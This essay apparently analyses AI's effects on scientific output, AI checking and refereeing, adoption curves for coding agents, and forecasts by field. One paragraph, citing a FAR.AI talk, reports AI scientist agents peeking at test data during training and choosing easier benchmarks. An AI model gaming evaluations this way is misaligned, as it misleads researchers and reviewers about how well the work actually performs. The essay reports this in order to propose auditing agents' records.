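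The largest study of how AI affects scientists' output looks at an older kind of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. On papers that experts had labelled, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed papers against false alarms. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

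Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others.

These gaps don't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because nobody assigned the tools at random. Well-funded or ambitious scientists may be quicker to try new methods. Prolific authors also have more chances to write a paper that counts as AI research. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, an author of five papers would have a 4% chance of at least one AI paper, and an author of 50 would have a 31% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, and concluded that AI itself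 contributes. It may, but those scientists could still differ in ambition or funding.

The study also provides little evidence about chatbots and coding agents. Most of the AI papers used methods such as support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into categories, and neural networks trained on one problem. A chemist who has Claude write the analysis code would probably not mention Claude in the abstract.

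To measure the range of topics, the team used a model that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They sampled batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, then compared the "diameter" each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists who built on AI papers also engaged 22% less with one another's work.

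The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers. Science as a whole can hardly have narrowed by that much, because fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI. Some of the difference may also come from shared vocabulary, since two papers that both describe a neural network may appear more similar than their subjects are. But if most scientists moved towards the topics AI users now choose, the narrowing could become serious.

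Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, and that funding priorities and a topic's original impact had almost nothing to do with it. The availability of data therefore seems to be the main cause. James Evans, one of the team, told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that it is fine for some scientists to work where data are plentiful, but that if everyone does, they will compete over smaller and smaller improvements. Evans wants funders to pay for data collection in neglected areas.

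Generative AI might have the same effect. About half of the scientists in Google's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it had broadened research agendas. Safe projects are usually easier to check, so a shortage of checking could make them even more attractive.

### Letting AI do the checking

If AI produces more results than people can check, it could also do some of the checking. The case for this is strongest for work done entirely on a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AI can repeat theoretical and computational work without extra physical resources. It suggests that science may eventually have to review the existing literature and discard findings that nobody can replicate.

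An example from economics suggests that human review will remain the slow step in checking results. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro had a model rerun published analyses, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles. If an economist needed one day per article to decide whether the discrepancies mattered, the review would take almost 14 working years.

Agents also leave better records than people do. A laboratory could keep an agent's reasoning, code and intermediate data, and search them later for fraud or incompetence. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that looked at the test data during training and chose easier benchmarks. A referee who sees only the finished paper could easily miss either problem, but both might be visible in the agent's records.

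AI is less dependable as a judge of ideas. In Co-Scientist's own tournament, its hypotheses ended up well ahead of those from other models. But Gottweis and colleagues report that when experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research problems, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so with only 11 problems the lead could easily be luck.

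A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), found a similar mismatch. In it, 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true. Some hypotheses came from the papers and others from AI. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, though a model trained on human ratings did better. Agreement with the scientists is an imperfect standard because they may be biased towards the ideas they chose to pursue. Still, a laboratory could use the trained model to shorten a list of hypotheses before an expert reads it.

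AI referees also disagree with each other. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, summarises a preprint in which recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six from one model to another. Whether a paper is accepted could then depend on which model the editor picked. Human referees are not very consistent either. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

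Adding more AI checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. In Schwartz's particle physics project, three models from different companies sometimes missed the same terms.

AI looks most useful for catching well-defined errors, such as a citation that doesn't support the claim, a miscalculated percentage or code that doesn't produce the published table. Google DeepMind recommends that journals and funders start by using it to check for such errors. Many still ban referees from using AI, and these bans are hard to enforce.

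Only experiments can show whether KIRA6 helps patients with leukaemia, but AI could help scientists learn more from each one. Zitnik suggests that AI could continuously review hypotheses against new results and link each result to the hypothesis that led to it, while scientists choose what to test. One failed experiment might then rule out several ideas in the backlog. The system would need to have access to negative results, though, and Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of such access among Co-Scientist's main weaknesses.

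## How quickly adoption could spread from here

Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, the share who used a coding agent more than once a week rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. The logistic formula can extend that rise into 2027 and beyond, but this requires guessing the share at which adoption will level off.

### Extending the curve

If the ceiling *K* is 100%, ln(*P*/(*K* − *P*)) rose from −1.39 in March to −0.41 in October, which gives a speed *b* of about 1.7 a year. At that speed, use would reach 80% in about November 2027. If many social scientists never want an agent and *K* is 60%, the same March and October adoption rates give a speed of 2.4 a year. Use would then reach 54% about eight months after October and level off just below 60%.

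Both curves pass through 20% and 40%. A curve with any other ceiling above 40% would too, because the formula has three unknowns and two surveys determine only two of them. The curves differ little at first, as the table shows.

| Ceiling *K* | Speed *b* per year | Mid-June 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.9 | 32% | 44% | 45% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 30% | 52% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.7 | 29% | 61% | 78% |

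Even a survey halfway between March and October would not have distinguished the curves, because they were only three points apart in June. The response rates 송 gives imply that the October figure is based on just over 600 people, so its margin of error is about four points. A similar survey in April 2027 could probably tell a ceiling of 60% from one of 100%.

Anthropic's free accounts do not explain the doubling, which covers only respondents without free access. The other figures are consistent with this. About 80% of the sample weren't using agents in March. If the control group, 27% of whom used agents regularly, is representative of them, they account for about 21 points of the October figure. The early adopters would account for the rest if roughly nine in ten still used agents. Including the 400 people with free accounts would have raised the total to about 46%.

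Those 400 also give some evidence about the ceiling on adoption. By the sixth month, 46% of them used agents regularly. If everyone who wasn't using agents in March had received the same offer and responded in the same way, about 55% of the whole sample would have been regular users by October. A ceiling of 45% therefore looks too low for this group. But the sample probably leans towards people who like AI, so adoption among their colleagues may level off at a lower share.

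Agent use among programmers grew at a speed of about 1.4 a year between 2025 and 2026, by a similarly rough calculation. Quantitative social scientists seem to have started using agents about a year later and then adopted them at least as fast.

### What speeds adoption up

OpenAI's free accounts for academics are the largest access programme with published numbers. 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). OpenAI then offered 50,000 more grants on a first-come, first-served basis, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators.

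Even the full 200,000 places would cover only about 2.5% of the world's roughly 8 million scientists. The places may also go to people who would have adopted AI anyway. At the launch in July, OpenAI limited the programme to selected universities with high research activity, and researchers at top universities already use agents more than researchers elsewhere.

In the Claude Code trial, adoption was 27% in the control group and 46% among people given two free months and a tutorial. Going from 27% to 46% takes about six months on the curve with a ceiling of 100%, so the offer brought adoption forward by roughly that long. If OpenAI's 200,000 places had the same effect, they would add 38,000 regular users, or 0.5% of all scientists.

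Adoption might spread faster where scientists can see their colleagues using research assistants. Murphy-Hill and colleagues concluded from Microsoft's rollout of coding assistants that companies should make it easy for engineers to see each other using the tools. A software firm can give a whole team access on the same day, but a scientist with a free account may be the only user in the department.

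Students could also spread agents to professors. They already use agents far more than tenured professors do, but it would take decades for them to replace today's professors. If an academic career lasts 30 years, newcomers replace only about 3% of professors a year. Students matter more as co-authors, because they can show a supervisor how an agent works.

Many researchers may also adopt agents because they fear falling behind. Anthropic asked its respondents to rate on a scale of 1 to 10 whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, and 88% answered above 5. When asked whether AI would make the social sciences better, 70% gave a lower rating than they had for productivity. Researchers who think agents are bad for the field may still feel obliged to use them because they compete for jobs with people who do.

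Grants work in a similar way. The survey found that agent users submitted more proposals than their peers. If 100 applicants each submit one proposal for 20 grants, each has a 20% chance of success. If the others start submitting 50% more, the chance for an applicant who still submits one falls to about 13%. In software firms, the pressure to adopt such tools usually comes from managers, who can set targets and pay for them. In universities, it falls most heavily on people without a permanent job, which may help explain why they use agents most.

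Prominent colleagues have added to the pressure to adopt AI agents. In January 2026, after more than a year of mostly looking for things that AI couldn't do, Pepinsky called Claude Code a "game-changer" in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*. By November, Rainey thought critics could no longer dispute the benefits of agents, and worried about using them too little as well as too much.

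Governments are also promoting AI in science, whereas software firms adopted it without any public programme. Anthropic, a partner in the US Genesis Mission, describes it as a multi-billion-dollar effort by industry, universities and government to speed up American science with AI. The Department of Energy runs the mission and is working with OpenAI to bring models to national laboratories and universities. That could help laboratory scientists in particular, since the national laboratories own expensive instruments that no single university department could buy.

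Britain's AI for Science Strategy includes a regular national survey of how researchers use AI and what stops them. RAND Europe's *AI in research* describes the first round, which covers many disciplines, career stages and kinds of AI tool. Asking the same questions over a few rounds would provide the extra data points needed to fit the logistic curve.

### What slows it down

Data rules are probably the hardest obstacle. An agent has to read the files it works on, which usually means sending some of their contents to an AI company's servers. Patient records, confidential census files and protected genomes often come with agreements about who may hold them. Blekhman notes that such agreements, and approvals for protected genomic data, can take many months.

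OpenAI promises not to train on data from its academic programme by default, but that does not help if a hospital's agreement forbids sharing data with third parties. Researchers can ask an agent to write code for made-up data in the same format, then run the code themselves on a secure computer. But the agent then can't see errors and fix them, which is much of what makes it better than a chatbot. A software firm, by contrast, owns most of its code and can decide once for all its engineers whether to share it. The problem is widespread enough that the Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), a policy playbook, devotes one of its three chapters to data governance and privacy.

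Slow purchasing seems to delay official adoption more than actual use. In a survey by the company Research Solutions of more than 400 professionals in universities, drug companies and other organisations, 87% used AI at least weekly, but 35% said their organisation had no formal AI strategy and 27% reported no specific AI budget (Library Learning Space, 2026). Many were presumably using free tools or their own accounts, much as programmers did before companies began to buy licences. People who care about AI are more likely to answer such a survey, so the 87% is probably too high for researchers in general.

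Personal accounts are fine for public data but become a problem when a laboratory wants an agent to use its internal databases, because someone then has to approve the connection and keep it secure. About half of the organisations in the survey also had no formal way to evaluate whether AI was working, so their managers would have little evidence to justify a large purchase.

Most journals allow AI as long as authors declare it, so they do little to stop scientists from using agents for analysis, but their slow peer review delays adoption. A programmer knows within days whether colleagues have accepted a change, and the corn farmers Griliches studied saw the result at the next harvest. A scientist who writes a paper with an agent may wait a year or more for the referees' verdict, so colleagues who want proof before trying an agent will wait at least as long.

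Training takes time as well. When Research Solutions asked what would help organisations use AI, the two most common answers, at 19% each, were examples of good practice and guidance on technical integration. OpenAI's programme offers training for different levels of experience. Programmers needed much less training to use Claude Code, because it worked in a terminal window that many of them already had open all day.

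Cost limits how much scientists use agents more than whether they use them. At about $100 a month each, subscriptions for a laboratory of ten people come to $12,000 a year, much less than a doctoral student costs. But a laboratory that wanted to run agents all day, as OpenAI's researchers do, would need far more money. In OpenAI's survey of its academic users, 43.8% named limited funding as a constraint on their work and 51.8% named limited time or staff. If an agent proves useful, a software company can pay for it from sales, but a university laboratory usually has to wait for its next grant.

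### The case for rapid change

People who expect rapid change think better models will make many of these obstacles less important. Anthropic's introduction to its science blog describes a "compressed 21st century" in which decades of progress happen in a few years. It also quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thinks we have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up research but still needs people.

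Agents are also spreading beyond programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's own data, reports that active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who weren't software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. Some of the new users probably came from other agents, so Codex's growth overstates the growth of agents in general.

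Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex. In June 2026 the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. This happened where people had the newest tools, paid nothing to use them, and had colleagues who all used the same thing. Adoption was also growing at other organisations, but it was lower and more uneven.

Some social scientists expect upheaval, and Brookings' *The train has left the station* suggests that many things in universities are about to change. Laboratory scientists have less reason to expect this soon. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on a test of research-level mathematics, while the Pro version solved 31.5% of tasks on GeneBench Pro, which covers biological data analysis. The two tests may not be equally hard, and newer models will have raised both scores, but the biology score had much more room to improve.

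### The case for a long lag

Blekhman expects universities to follow a path more like the one companies took with computers, or a slower one. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after companies had retrained people and redesigned their work.

Electric motors took even longer. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, compares them with computers. American factories could buy electricity from power stations from the early 1880s, but motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove their machines in 1899, and only reached about half around 1920. At that speed, growth along a logistic curve from 10% to 90% would take about 30 years. The same growth in the use of agents among social scientists would take less than three years,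 if the ceiling is 100%.

Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after engineers put a small motor on each machine and arranged factories around the flow of work. Similarly, a scientist who uses an agent to clean data faster but still waits for the same grant and referees has sped up one task without reorganizing the work around it.

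Blekhman estimates that scientists wait 12 to 18 months between submitting a grant proposal and receiving the money. A project that spent 15 months waiting for a grant, two years on research and a year in review would take 51 months. If AI halved the research time, the project would finish 12 months sooner. If the grant arrived within a month instead, it would finish 14 months sooner without any AI. This example exaggerates the delay from waiting a little, because most scientists work on something else while they wait.

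Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs with AI. The others are machine-learning infrastructure, rapid synthesis, quality control, testing in cells, and testing in mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby.

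The comparison with motors and computers has weak points. Installing an agent doesn't require rebuilding a factory, and a new model reaches every subscriber the day it is released. Blekhman also cites a study in which about 90% of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity over the past three years, but most of that period came before capable agents. At Microsoft, engineers who adopted agents merged 24% more pull requests within four months, without reorganising on the scale that factories did in the 1920s.

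But merged code is an intermediate product, and review kept some of the gains from reaching finished software at the companies Chen and Stratton studied. Agents therefore seem likely to spread far faster than motors did, but some of the gains will probably come only after slower changes in how scientists fund, approve and check research.

### Published forecasts and their record

When OpenAI asked its academic users about a discovery that would take ten years without AI, 72% expected it at least three years sooner with AI, and 21.6% expected it seven to ten years sooner. The typical respondent therefore expects progress between 1.4 and 3.3 times as fast. EconoTimes points out that these are only expectations. Few of the programme's users seem to be handing whole projects to AI yet, since only 0.4% of their scientific messages asked for research from start to finish.

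Kevin Weil forecast that 2026 would be for science what 2025 was for software engineering, and that forecast can soon be judged. It looks about right for quantitative social scientists, since their regular use of agents doubled within the year. It is wrong for wet labs, where AI has hardly changed the physical work.

Earlier AI forecasts have a mixed record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counted four as wrong: Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

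Five forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate from, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be overconfident. Some of the forecasts that missed may also have just been early. By mid-2026, 68% of the developers in the JetBrains survey used agents every day, which is close to what Altman predicted, at least for one profession.

Forecasts of test scores, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict AI's progress. They expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50%. People seem to underestimate how quickly models improve and overestimate how quickly the improvement changes a job, and scientists may well do the same.

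### Rough time ranges

The ranges below are judgements, and each has perhaps a two-in-three chance of containing the true date. "Use" means that at least half of the researchers in a field use an agent more than once a week, for any part of their work. "Gains" means that researchers with agents finish at least a quarter more work than they would without them, on the same budget, and that a fair comparison can show this. Finished work would mean papers that pass review for an economist, and approved treatments for a clinical researcher.

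The curves above give a starting point for computational fields. Social scientists in Anthropic's sample would pass 50% adoption in early 2027, whether the ceiling is 60% or 100%, and their less enthusiastic colleagues might take another year or two. AI researchers probably passed 50% some time ago.

Other fields started lower. Education and public health, for example, were at about 5% in March. A field at that level would reach 50% by the end of 2027 if adoption spread as fast as it did among social scientists, or in autumn 2029 at half that speed. Half is a reasonable guess for fields that gain less from coding, because hybrid corn spread about half as fast in states where farmers had less to gain. The upper ends of the ranges allow for data rules and for scientists who rarely analyse their own data.

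Gains depend on the slowest steps, such as clinical trials. At the historical pace of trials, an AI-designed drug that enters Phase II in 2027 would reach the market around 2035. A drug that AI first proposes in 2030 would take until about 2045 if laboratory work took five years.

| Kind of research | Use | Gains | What the gains wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational (economics, statistics, AI research) | 2026–2028 | 2027–2030, perhaps already at AI companies | Access to data, writing and review |
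| Mixed (psychology, ecology, genomics) | 2028–2031 | 2029–2035 | Participants, field seasons and samples |
| Laboratory (cell biology, chemistry) | 2028–2032 | 2030–2038 | Automated laboratories, better choice of experiments |
| Clinical (drug trials, patient studies) | 2028–2032 | 2035–2045 | Recruitment, follow-up and regulators |

On a looser definition, many of these fields may already be past halfway, since nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used some form of AI every day. Clinical researchers could also save a lot of time on protocols and regulatory documents before 2030 without any more treatments reaching patients.
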